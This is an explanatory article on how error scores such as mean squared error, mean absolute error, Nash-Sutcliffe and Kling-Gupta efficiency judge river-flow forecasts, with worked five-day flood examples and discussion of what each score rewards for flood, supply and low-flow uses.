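# Do mean squared error and mean absolute error mislead for river-flow forecasts? Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, Kling-Gupta efficiency and peak-timing error as checks on learned models

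## River-flow forecasts and how they are scored

A river-flow forecast is an estimate of how much water will pass a given point on a river over the coming hours, days or weeks. Flood agencies, reservoir operators and water regulators rely on these forecasts, and over the last decade neural networks have come to produce many of the most accurate ones. To compare models, researchers reduce years of daily errors to a single number. Two common choices, used in almost every kind of forecasting, are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). Hydrologists also use their own scores, chiefly the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which measures error against a benchmark, and the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation, variability and volume. Lamontagne, Barber and Vogel (2020), in *Improved Estimators of Model Performance Efficiency for Skewed Hydrologic Data*,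 describe NSE and KGE as the most widely used measures of fit in hydrology. A model can do well on any of these scores and still be a bad basis for a particular decision, such as when to evacuate a street.

### Discharge, basins and the shape of the data

Discharge, or streamflow, is the volume of water that passes a point on a river per unit of time, usually in cubic metres or cubic feet per second. A hydrograph is a chart of discharge against time. The water comes from the basin (also called the catchment or watershed), the area of land that drains to that point. Each gauge on a river therefore has its own basin, which contains the basins of any gauges upstream.

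Flow can change very fast in small basins. The US Geological Survey's *Streamflow and the Water Cycle* gives the example of Peachtree Creek in Atlanta, where about two inches of rain fell on the basin on 24 December 2002 and the creek rose from 43 to 6,630 cubic feet per second within hours. A large river may take days to rise and days more to fall, because water from the far end of the basin has a long way to travel.

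Daily flow is heavily skewed, with many low values and a few very large ones. Blum, Archfield and Vogel (2017), in *On the probability distribution of daily streamflow in the United States*, studied 398 gauges on rivers in near-natural condition, each with at least 40 years of daily records, and note that daily flows often range over many orders of magnitude. Mihailović, Nikolić-Đorić and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Daily Streamflow Complexity by Kolmogorov Measures and Lyapunov Exponent*, tabulated the flow of the Brazos River in Texas at twelve gauges from 1989 to 2016. At Seymour, the furthest upstream, the mean was 223.5 cubic feet per second, the median 51 and the maximum 30,700. The lower and upper quartiles were 130 apart, so the upper quartile was at most 181 (the median plus 130). The river therefore ran below its mean on more than three days in four, and its largest flood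 was about 34 standard deviations above the mean. Flow at Richmond, far downstream, is less skewed, with a mean of 8,524, a median of 2,855 and a largest flood 7 standard deviations above the mean.

Flow also follows the seasons. Snowmelt-fed rivers run high in spring or summer, and rain-fed rivers in the wet months. A wet basin drains slowly, so tomorrow's flow is usually close to today's. Mihailović and colleagues removed the seasonal cycle from the Brazos records and measured how long the correlation between one day's flow and a later day's took to fall below 0.37. This ranged from 7 to 52 days across the gauges.

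### Simulation and forecasting

Hydrologists use the word "prediction" for two different tasks. A simulation computes a river's flow over a period from that period's weather, without using any measured flow. A forecast estimates the flow some time ahead (the lead time) using only information available when the forecast is made. Beven and Young (2013) set out these definitions in *A guide to good practice in modeling semantics for authors and referees* and would rather hydrologists dropped "prediction" altogether. They point out that most published forecasts are really hindcasts, made on past data as if the later part of the record did not exist yet. They also object to a hybrid that starts from measured flow but uses the rain that actually fell after the forecast began. It looks like a forecast but leaves out the hardest part, which is forecasting the rain.

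Some recent systems fall between the two definitions. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts discharge for the day of issue and each of the next seven days from 365 days of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and 84 fixed attributes of the basin. The model uses real forecasts of future weather, but its inputs don't include measured discharge, so it has to infer how wet the basin is from the weather alone, as a simulation does.

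*HydroDiffusion* (2025) reports tests of the same family of models, first on 531 basins with observed weather and then with archived weather forecasts as input. The first kind of test measures how well a model turns rain into flow, but a good score on it does not show that the model will be useful five days ahead, when the rain must also be forecast.

### Conceptual models and learned models

A conceptual model treats the basin as a few connected stores of water, with simple rules for moving water between them. In HBV, a Swedish model used on most continents, snow builds up or melts depending on temperature, water soaks into a soil store that loses some to evaporation, and the rest drains through two more stores to the river. In the simplest rule, a store releases a fixed fraction *k* of its contents each day. With *k* = 0.1 and 100 mm of water in store, it releases 10 mm on the first day,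 9 on the second and 8.1 on the third, which gives the slow decline seen on a hydrograph after a storm. Hydrologists can't measure *k* directly for a whole basin, so they calibrate it. They run the model over past weather with many candidate values and keep those whose simulated flow best fits the gauge record, according to a chosen score. The basic form of HBV has about nine parameters that are calibrated this way.

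A learned model has no such rules written into it. It is usually a neural network with many thousands of parameters, and researchers train it by fitting the whole relation between weather and flow to past data. The most common type in hydrology is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a memory state, a list of numbers that it updates at every time step. Components called gates control how much new weather enters the state, how much of the old state is kept and how much of it goes into the output. The state is like a set of stores whose rules come entirely from the data. Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *Rainfall–Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network*, trained LSTMs of this kind on 516 US basins and got clearly higher NSE than the US National Water Model, a traditional process-based system, at both daily and hourly resolution.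 A transformer, the design behind RiverFormer, has no running state. It processes the whole past year at once, divided in RiverFormer's case into 91 four-day blocks, and learns which blocks to weight when computing each day's flow.

Hydrologists traditionally calibrated a model to one basin at a time. Learned models usually do better with regional training, in which one network learns from many basins together and uses fixed attributes such as area or soil type to tell them apart. RiverFormer, for example, was trained on 3,616 gauges. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) uses a regional LSTM as its benchmark because earlier work had found regional training more accurate than training basin by basin.

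For some years regional LSTMs beat conceptual models by a wide margin, but the gap has nearly closed, at least in Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), where 1 is a perfect fit. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) describes a model of connected stores with 35 parameters per basin and no daily neural network. On 602 British basins its median NSE was 0.863, against 0.869 for an LSTM, and on 593 US basins it was 0.765 against 0.751. Ensembles of three LSTMs still scored 0.003 to 0.012 higher than the equivalent ensemble of Xia's model. When models score this closely, their ranking can depend on exactly what the score measures.

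### The basic measures, on five days of flow

Here is an invented five-day hydrograph with one flood in it, together with a model's simulation of it, both in cubic metres per second.

| Day | Observed | Simulated | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | +5 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | +5 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | −30 | 900 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | +5 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | +5 | 25 |

Write $o_t$ for the observed flow on day $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated flow and $n$ for the number of days. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and the mean absolute error is the average size of the errors with their signs dropped:

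$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-o_t)^2=\frac{1000}{5}=200$$

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|s_t-o_t|=\frac{50}{5}=10$$

The MAE is in the same unit as the flow. The MSE is in squared units, so people often quote its square root, here about 14.1 cubic metres per second. Models can also be trained to minimise the MSE, as the regional LSTM was in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins*.

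The other three quantities describe the two series themselves. The mean is the sum divided by the number of days: $\bar{o}=30$ for the observations and $\bar{s}=28$ for the simulation. The standard deviation measures how far the flow typically strays from its mean:

$$\sigma_o=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(o_t-\bar{o})^2}=\sqrt{680}\approx 26.1$$

The same calculation for the simulation gives $\sigma_s=\sqrt{176}\approx 13.3$. The simulated flow varies only about half as much as the recorded flow, as expected when the simulation gives a flood of 50 and the gauge recorded 80.

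The linear correlation *r* measures how closely the two series rise and fall together:

$$r=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t-\bar{s})(o_t-\bar{o})}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_o}=\frac{330}{\sqrt{176\times 680}}\approx 0.95$$

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points on a plot of simulated against observed flow fall exactly on a rising straight line. That line need not be the line of perfect agreement. Doubling every simulated value, or adding 100 to each, would leave *r* at 0.95, so a model can have a correlation this high and still simulate a flood that is much too small.

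### Whether a score supports a use

Whether the simulation in the table is any good depends on what someone wants to do with it. A validity check tests whether a good score supports the proposed use of the model. In educational testing, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* argues that one validates a proposed use of the scores, not the test by itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. Beven and Young make a similar complaint about hydrology, where a decision maker may face several models that have all passed as "validated" in some sense. The word carries little information until the modeller explains how the validation was done.

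Flood warning services need to know the height of the peak and when it will arrive, sometimes to within hours. Gauch and colleagues point out that the same volume of water can be a nuisance when spread over a day but a threat to life when it arrives within a few hours, a difference that a daily average hides. If the river in the table leaves its banks at 60 cubic metres per second, the simulation would trigger no warning despite its correlation of 0.95, because its flow never gets that high.

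A water-supply manager filling a reservoir cares about the total volume over weeks or months. Over these five days the observed river delivered about 12.96 million cubic metres and the simulated one about 12.10 million, a shortfall of under 7%, which may well be tolerable. If the model had put the flood on day 4 instead of day 3, with the total unchanged, it would have made little difference to the manager.

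A regulator who protects low flows needs to know how little water is in the river on dry days to decide how much farmers may pump or how much treated wastewater a town may release. On days 1 and 5 the simulated flow is 15 and the true flow is 10, so the regulator would be counting on 50% more water than there is. Those two days together contribute 50 of the 1,000 units of squared error. Halving the error on the flood day alone would cut the MSE by more than two thirds without helping the regulator.

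Working systems can also rank differently on NSE and on flood detection. Ozer and colleagues compared RiverFormer with other global models on 1,033 gauges, and it had the highest median NSE at every lead time. They then scored the models on floods using F1, which rewards catching real floods and penalises false alarms. RiverFormer again came first for floods of a size that recurs every 1.5 or 2 years. RiverMamba, which is trained with extra weight on extremes, led for 5- and 10-year floods, and GloFAS, a physics-based system, led for 20-year floods. This is weak evidence that RiverFormer is worse at rare floods, because the number of events fell from 6,718 to 92 as the floods got rarer, the GloFAS series was a reconstruction of past flows and not a forecast, and RiverMamba takes that same series as an input. But the NSE ranking doesn't settle the question either, so a flood agency choosing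 between these systems would need to compare their scores on floods.

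## What mean squared error and mean absolute error reward

A river forecaster usually sees several possible outcomes and has to publish one number. The best number depends on how someone will score it. Suppose a storm is approaching a small basin. It has a 70% chance of missing, in which case tomorrow's flow will be 20 cubic metres per second, and a 30% chance of hitting, in which case the flow will be 120. Here are three forecasts and the average error to expect from each:

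| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 50 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 120 | 7,000 | 70 |

The forecast of 50 is the mean of the possible outcomes (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 120), so it has the lowest expected squared error, even though tomorrow's flow will be either 20 or 120. The forecast of 20 is the median, so it has the lowest expected absolute error.

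### The mean and the median as targets

The same holds for any set of outcomes. Write $Y$ for the unknown flow, $x$ for the forecast and $m$ for the mean of $Y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]=\text{Var}(Y)+(x-m)^2$$

The variance of $Y$ is the same whatever the forecast, so the expected squared error is lowest at $x=m$. Raising the forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step if the flow turns out below $x$, and reduces it by the same step if the flow turns out above $x$. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected absolute error when the flow is more likely than not to end up above $x$, and lowering it does so in the opposite case. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, where the flow is equally likely to end up above or below the forecast.

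All these probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows, so statisticians speak of the conditional mean and the conditional median. A neural network trained on MSE has no explicit list of outcomes, but its training data contain many days with similar weather and different flows, and predicting the average of those flows minimises the squared error. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) state in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* that the training loss determines which quantity the model predicts, provided that the model's form can represent the true relation.

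Current systems still use versions of squared error. *AIFL* (2026) describes a global LSTM for daily streamflow whose loss divides each squared error by the variance of flow in that basin, so that large rivers don't dominate training. The divisor is constant for each basin, so the forecast that minimizes the loss on any one river is still the conditional mean.

### Consistent scoring functions

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, built a general theory around this link between scores and targets. A scoring function $S(x,y)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $x$ when $y$ occurs. It is consistent for a target, such as the mean, if forecasting that target never has a higher expected penalty than forecasting anything else. In symbols, for every probability distribution $F$ of the outcome (within some broad class), with $t$ the value of the target under $F$ and $x$ any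 other forecast,

$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(t,Y)]\le\mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)]$$

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a target if only that target minimizes the expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean as long as the variance is finite, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Other targets need other functions. For example, a forecaster who wants the flow that the river has only a 10% chance of exceeding can use a version of absolute error that penalizes each unit of underestimation nine times as heavily as each unit of overestimation.

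Some targets have no strictly consistent scoring function. One is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, a popular risk measure in finance. A flood agency might want forecasts of this average for its rivers, but no score on those forecasts alone would reliably rank the correct forecast first.

A simulation in the same paper shows what happens when the score doesn't match the forecast's target. Gneiting generated 100,000 values of a volatile asset price, which is never negative and has occasional large spikes, like flow in a small, flashy river. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true conditional mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

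The statistician lost to a constant forecast of 0.05, which is clearly less skilful, because the statistician forecast means and absolute error rewards medians. Another forecaster with the same knowledge, who issued the median (0.455 times the mean), reduced the absolute error to 0.86. The same problem arises when two river models are compared on MAE but one was trained on MSE and the other on MAE. The MAE-trained model has an advantage unrelated to how well it has learned the basin.

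### How much water the median loses

For skewed quantities like river flow, the median can be far below the mean. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the flow follows a bell curve, is a simple model of this skew. If the logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the median flow is $e^{\mu}$ and the mean flow is $e^{\mu+\tau^2/2}$, so

$$\frac{\text{median}}{\text{mean}}=e^{-\tau^2/2}$$

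With $\tau=1$, about two thirds of outcomes lie between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, and the median is 61% of the mean. A model trained with MAE that learned to predict the median perfectly would therefore forecast 39% too little water on average.

The $\tau$ in this formula is the forecaster's uncertainty about a single day's flow, not the spread of the river's whole record, which is usually much larger. For a forecast of tomorrow's flow in a wet basin, $\tau$ might be 0.25, which puts the median only 3% below the mean. The gap is 12% when $\tau$ is 0.5 and 68% when it is 1.5. An MAE-trained model's forecasts therefore fall furthest below the mean where flow is hardest to predict, such as in storms, in dry basins with patchy rain and at long lead times. The shortfall in a river's total volume depends on how much of its water flows under those conditions.

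The mean is the better target for a reservoir manager, because the expected volume for a week is the sum of the seven daily means, and medians don't add up this way. The same problem arises when modellers train on the squared error of the logarithm of flow to give low flows more weight. The best forecast under that loss is the exponential of the mean logarithm, which is the median if flow is lognormal.

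Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that neither measure is inherently better. The RMSE (the square root of the MSE) is optimal when errors follow a normal distribution, and the MAE when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. Both distributions are symmetric, so their mean and median coincide, and the choice of measure only affects how precisely a modeller can fit the model to limited data. With skewed flow, the mean and median differ, so the choice also changes what the model forecasts. Hodson adds that other measures are better when errors follow neither distribution, as is often the case for river flow.

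### The three parts of the squared error

MSE mixes several kinds of fault, which some algebra can separate. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split it into correlation, variability and volume. Write $\mu_s$ and $\mu_o$ for the mean simulated and observed flow, with $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_o$ and $r$ as before. The error on day $t$ is

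$$s_t-o_t=\big[(s_t-\mu_s)-(o_t-\mu_o)\big]+(\mu_s-\mu_o)$$

The square bracket averages to zero over the record, so when we square both sides and take the average, the cross term drops out:

$$\text{MSE}=\sigma_s^2+\sigma_o^2-2r\sigma_s\sigma_o+(\mu_s-\mu_o)^2$$

Replacing $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_o^2$ with $(\sigma_s-\sigma_o)^2+2\sigma_s\sigma_o$ gives the form in the paper:

$$\text{MSE}=2\sigma_s\sigma_o(1-r)+(\sigma_s-\sigma_o)^2+(\mu_s-\mu_o)^2$$

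The correlation term, $2\sigma_s\sigma_o(1-r)$, reflects errors in timing and shape. It grows when the simulated river rises on the wrong day, recedes too quickly or misses a storm. Gupta and colleagues point out that $r$ combines all these faults in one number. The variability term, $(\sigma_s-\sigma_o)^2$, compares the spread of flows and ignores their order in time. It is large if simulated floods are too low and dry spells too wet, or if the simulated river swings too widely. The volume term, $(\mu_s-\mu_o)^2$, is zero when the model simulates the right total volume of water.

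The five-day flood in the previous section has an MSE of 200, which is the sum of a correlation term of 31.9, a variability term of 164.1 and a volume term of 4. More than four fifths of the error therefore comes from the simulated flow varying too little, which the MSE alone does not show.

Forecasts with the same MSE can have different faults. The observed flow over the five days was 10, 20, 80, 30 and 10 cubic metres per second. The table compares the earlier simulation, here called "damped", with two new ones. It also gives the variability ratio alpha ($\sigma_s/\sigma_o$) and the bias ratio beta ($\mu_s/\mu_o$), which both equal 1 for a perfect simulation.

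| Simulation | Flow on days 1 to 5 | r | alpha | beta | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 15, 25, 50, 35, 15 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 200 | 10 |
| Too wet | 24.1, 34.1, 94.1, 44.1, 24.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 200 | 14.1 |
| Jumbled | 20, 10, 80, 10, 30 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 | 12 |

The "too wet" simulation adds 14.1 to every day's flow, so its timing and spread are perfect, but it overstates the volume by almost half. The "jumbled" simulation has the right flows in the wrong order, except for the flood, which it gets exactly right. Both exceed 60, where the river overflows its banks, and would trigger a warning. The damped simulation is the only one of the three that misses the flood, yet it has the lowest MAE.

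### Why the lowest MSE comes with too little variation

The variability term is zero when alpha is 1, so one might expect the lowest MSE there too. But $\sigma_s$ also appears in the correlation term. Suppose the simulated volume is right and $r$ is fixed at some value below 1. Then the MSE depends only on $\sigma_s$:

$$\text{MSE}=\sigma_s^2-2r\sigma_s\sigma_o+\sigma_o^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $\sigma_s$ is $2\sigma_s-2r\sigma_o$, which is zero when $\sigma_s=r\sigma_o$. The lowest MSE is therefore $\sigma_o^2(1-r^2)$, at alpha = $r$. When a simulation is partly out of step with the river, making it more variable reduces the error on days when it swings the right way and increases it on days when it swings the wrong way. Once alpha exceeds $r$, the increase outweighs the reduction.

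At alpha = 1 the MSE is $2\sigma_o^2(1-r)$, which is $2/(1+r)$ times the minimum. Simulating the full variability therefore raises the MSE by less than 3% when $r$ is 0.95, by 18% when $r$ is 0.7 and by a third when $r$ is 0.5. MSE thus rewards flattening the hydrograph most where the river is hardest to predict.

Whether this matters in practice depends on whether a model can change its alpha without changing its $r$ much, which a model with rigid rules might not be able to do. Gupta and colleagues ran a simple conceptual model of the Leaf River in Mississippi with random parameter values, and the runs covered much of the theoretical range of $r$ and alpha. When they calibrated another conceptual model on NSE, which ranks simulations of one river exactly as MSE does, alpha came out close to $r$ in most of 49 Austrian basins.

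MSE favours flattening only until alpha falls to $r$, though. The damped simulation has an alpha of 0.51 and an $r$ of 0.95, so it is much flatter than that. Multiplying its departures from the mean by 1.875 and correcting the volume reduces the MSE from 200 to 61 and raises the peak from 50 to 71, above the river's banks. When a model's alpha is well below its $r$, a modeller should look for another cause of the flattening, such as rainfall data that miss the heaviest storms.

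There is also a good defence of the flattening that remains. Suppose a forecaster knows everything that the available information can tell about the river, and issues the exact conditional mean every day. The observed variance then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{flow})=\text{Var}(\text{conditional mean})+\text{average remaining uncertainty}$$

The best possible mean forecast has a lower variance than the river flow, and the difference is exactly the variance of the part that nobody could have foreseen. The forecast's covariance with the observations equals its own variance, so alpha equals $r$. A forecaster who was asked for the mean does not need to correct this lower variance. Forcing the forecast to vary as much as the river would add swings for which there was no evidence.

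### Two regression slopes, and what they mean for floods

The same result causes a problem for floods, which Gupta and colleagues describe with two regression lines. The first gives the average observed flow for a given simulated flow, and its slope is $r/\alpha$. The second gives the average simulated flow for a given observed flow, and its slope is $r\alpha$. With perfect data and a perfect model, both slopes would be 1. At the lowest MSE, where $\alpha = r$, the first slope is 1 and the second is $r^2$.

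They used NSE to calibrate a version of HBV to five years of daily flow in Austria's Pitten River, which drains 277 square kilometres, and got $r=0.86$ and $\alpha=0.90$. The slope of observed on simulated flow was 0.96, so for a given simulated flow, the observed flow was on average roughly the same. The slope of simulated on observed flow was only 0.77. When the river ran 10 cubic metres per second above its mean, the simulated flow was on average only 7.7 above the simulated mean.

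Both slopes describe the same points. At the highest simulated flows, around 10 cubic metres per second, a few observed peaks were far above the line and more observed flows were slightly below it, so the differences balanced out. But on days when the observed flow exceeded 10 cubic metres per second, the simulation was usually too low. In dry spells, the simulated flow tends to be too high.

Gupta and colleagues consider the 0.77 the more sensible slope for unusual conditions, because it addresses the question "If a flood occurs, can we forecast (simulate) it?" Lee, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Hydrologic Forecasting Using Ensemble Conditional Bias-Penalized Kalman Filter*, draw a similar distinction. Type-I conditional bias comes from detecting an effect that isn't there, such as a flood that never comes, and Type-II bias comes from missing a real one. They note that calibration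 can reduce Type-I bias but not Type-II bias, and they add a penalty for Type-II bias to the procedure that updates a forecasting model's state.

The product of the two slopes is always $r^2$, so rescaling alone can't bring both to 1. That requires a higher $r$, from better rainfall data or a better model. Stretching the Pitten simulation until floods reached full height on average would require an alpha of 1/0.86, or 1.16. The slope of observed on simulated flow would then drop to 0.74, so high forecasts would overshoot on average, and the MSE would be 35% above its minimum.

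A flood service might accept that trade, but the slope of 0.77 can't show that a model is faulty. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which the truth is known. The outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knows the part of it that is predictable, which accounts for a third of the variance. An "extremist" has the same knowledge and adds 2.5 to every forecast. An "unconditional" forecaster knows nothing about the individual case and always forecasts 0. They drew 10,000 cases and scored all three forecasters, once on every case and once only on the cases in which the outcome fell in the highest 5%:

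| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores best on extreme outcomes, though it is by far the worst forecaster overall. In this set-up the perfect forecast is on average one third of the outcome, so its slope of forecast on observation is 1/3, which equals $r^2$. Even the best possible forecast will therefore look too low for a flood twice as high as usual. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive. If people check forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster can exaggerate the chance of a disaster without penalty, because nobody looks at the false alarms.

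Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by the forecast instead. On the days when a model simulated more than 10 cubic metres per second, the average observed flow should be about as high as the average simulated flow. A model that forecasts the conditional mean will pass this test, up to sampling error, and the Pitten model comes close, with a slope of 0.96. The damped five-day simulation fails, with a slope of 1.875, and should have varied much more, even by the standard of MSE.

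So the slope of simulated on observed flow is useful for warning users that forecasts of the floods they care about will tend to be too low. It is a poor basis for choosing between models unless one also counts false alarms. Neither slope gives a flood service what it needs to decide whether to warn people. In the storm example at the start of this section, the correct mean forecast is 50, below the 60 at which the imaginary river floods, yet the river has a 30% chance of flooding badly. If a warning costs much less than 30% of the damage it would prevent, the service should issue one, and it can only know this from the probability.

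### Reading a mean as a hydrograph

Uncertainty about timing causes a similar problem, even when a flood is certain. Suppose the five-day flood is equally likely to peak at 80 on day 3 or day 4. The last line of the table is the mean of the two possible hydrographs.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early flood | 10 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Late flood | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
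| Mean of the two | 10 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 20 |

The mean forecast has the right volume and an MSE of 330 whichever flood occurs. A forecaster who commits to one of the two possible hydrographs has an expected MSE of 660, zero half the time and 1,320 the other half, so the mean is the better forecast by MSE. But the mean peaks at 55, which is within the banks, although the river is certain to rise above them. The mean is computed correctly, but it would be a mistake to read it as the hydrograph the river will follow.

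Daily medians can mislead even more. If the flood is equally likely to come on any of three days, the chance of a flood on each day is below one half, so none of the three medians shows one.

*Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) describes a hydrological model's output as a summary of the probability distribution of the flow, given the weather, rather than one of the flows that might occur. *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memo from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts about a score for forecasts that give a range of outcomes, shows how easily people confuse the two. Its example is an invented ten-day forecast with eleven possible hydrographs, which have similar total volumes and differ mainly in the day of the peak. If someone sorts the eleven values on each day, then joins the lowest values into one line, the second lowest into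 another and so on, the new lines look like hydrographs but suggest that the volume is very uncertain and the day of the peak is well known. Machine-learned forecasts need particular care, according to the memo, because nothing guarantees that a model's predictions for successive days form a physically plausible sequence.

Some uses need a realistic hydrograph, for example to count how many days a year a river will be above its banks or too low for a water intake. In *On the deterministic and stochastic use of hydrologic models*, Farmer and Vogel (2016) tested a simple linear model and a more detailed rainfall-runoff model. Leaving out the residuals (the differences between observed and simulated flow) biased the distribution of simulated flows, and adding residuals back at random improved it. In *Distribution-Based Model Evaluation and Diagnostics*, Vrugt (2024) goes further and argues that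 hydrologists should train and score models on whole probability distributions, because reducing a distribution to its mean or median discards information. Vrugt says the loss is small when the distribution is close to normal but can be very large otherwise.

Suppose we add random residuals to a perfect conditional mean forecast, with the same variance as the real residuals but independent of them. The simulated flow now varies as much as the river, but its errors combine the real and random residuals, so its MSE doubles. Its correlation with the river falls from $r$ to $r^2$, for example from 0.86 to 0.74. Ranking by MSE would therefore favour the smooth forecast, even for counting floods, where the noisy one would usually give a more accurate count.

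## Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency: error measured against a benchmark

An MSE of 200 is hard to judge without knowing the river. It corresponds to a typical error of about 14 cubic metres per second. That is a serious error for the five-day flood in the previous sections, where the flow averages 30, but on the lower Mississippi it would be less than a thousandth of the mean flow, too small for any gauge to detect.

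By the end of the 1960s hydrologists were building many computer models of runoff but had no agreed way to compare them. Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I*, complained that published results often made comparison impossible. They proposed comparing a model's squared error with that of a "no model" benchmark, which predicts the average observed flow at every time step.

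### What the values mean

In the notation of the earlier sections, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (s_t-o_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_t-\bar{o})^2}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_o^2}$$

Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is the share of the variance in the observed flow that the model accounts for. The observed flow in the five-day flood has a variance of 680, so an MSE of 200 gives an NSE of 1 − 200/680, or 0.71.

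A perfect simulation scores 1. A flat line at the observed mean has an MSE equal to the variance of the observed flows, so it scores 0. A model with a larger squared error than the flat line scores below 0, and there is no lower limit.

A model with a negative NSE can still be useful. Suppose a model simulates the five-day flood perfectly but one day late, giving 10, 10, 20, 80 and 30 where the gauge recorded 10, 20, 80, 30 and 10. Its MSE is 1,320 and its NSE is −0.94. The flat line of 30 scores higher but would never trigger a warning, while the late simulation does show a flood of 80 coming. The flat line also uses information that no real forecaster has, because the average flow of a period can't be known until the period is over.

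Nash and Sutcliffe wanted the score mainly as a tool for building models. A modeller would start with something simple, calibrate it, measure its efficiency, add a component (a snow store, say) and measure again. To judge the new component, they divided the gain in efficiency by the gain that was still possible:

$$\frac{\text{NSE}_2-\text{NSE}_1}{1-\text{NSE}_1}$$

A component that raises NSE from 0.80 to 0.85 removes a quarter of the remaining squared error, and one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half. The same gain in NSE therefore removes a larger share of the remaining error when NSE is already high.

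They also allowed the sums to include only selected moments, such as the peaks of the hydrograph. But choosing those moments by looking at the observed peaks will favour models that overpredict, like the extremist forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues.

### The same three faults on a new scale

The previous section split the MSE into correlation, variability and volume. Dividing that expression by the observed variance gives the form of NSE that Gupta and colleagues published in 2009. Write alpha for $\sigma_s/\sigma_o$ as before, and $\beta_n$ for the bias divided by the observed standard deviation, $(\mu_s-\mu_o)/\sigma_o$. Then

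$$\frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma_o^2}=1+\alpha^2-2\alpha r+\beta_n^2 \quad\text{and so}\quad \text{NSE}=2\alpha r-\alpha^2-\beta_n^2$$

Here are the three terms for the damped, too wet and jumbled simulations, which all had an MSE of 200:

| Simulation | $2\alpha r$ | $\alpha^2$ | $\beta_n^2$ | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Too wet | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Jumbled | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

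One simulation misses the flood, one has almost 50% more water than the river, and one has the days in the wrong order, but all three have the same NSE.

The formula also limits NSE to $r^2$, which a model reaches when alpha equals $r$ and the volume is right. An NSE of 0.8 therefore requires a correlation of at least 0.89. At that correlation, a model with perfect variability and volume scores $2r-1$, or 0.79.

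### Why NSE ranks models exactly as MSE does

Models tested on the same river over the same period are compared with the same observations, so $\sigma_o^2$ is the same for all of them and NSE is a decreasing linear function of MSE. The model with the lower MSE therefore always has the higher NSE. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between RMSE and NSE Across Evaluation Scenarios* (2026) proves this and shows that the two metrics still agree when the models are tested on a longer record, as long as both models use the same one.

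NSE therefore adds a scale and a benchmark to MSE, but it can't reveal any fault that MSE doesn't show. A low RMSE and a high NSE for the same river are the same evidence reported twice. The RSR, which is the RMSE divided by the observed standard deviation, is also redundant because it equals $\sqrt{1-\text{NSE}}$. *Model evaluation guidelines for systematic quantification of accuracy in watershed simulations* (Moriasi, Arnold and colleagues, 2007) recommends judging models by NSE, RSR and percent bias (the error in total volume), but of these only percent bias adds information to NSE. MAE can disagree with NSE because it weights errors differently.

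Williams argued in 2025 that hydrologists should stop using NSE and KGE and report errors such as the RMSE instead. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, reply that this would not fix the underlying problem, because both kinds of score mix up a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. They also value NSE and KGE for standardised tests in which many groups compare models. On a single river, replacing NSE with RMSE does not change how models rank.

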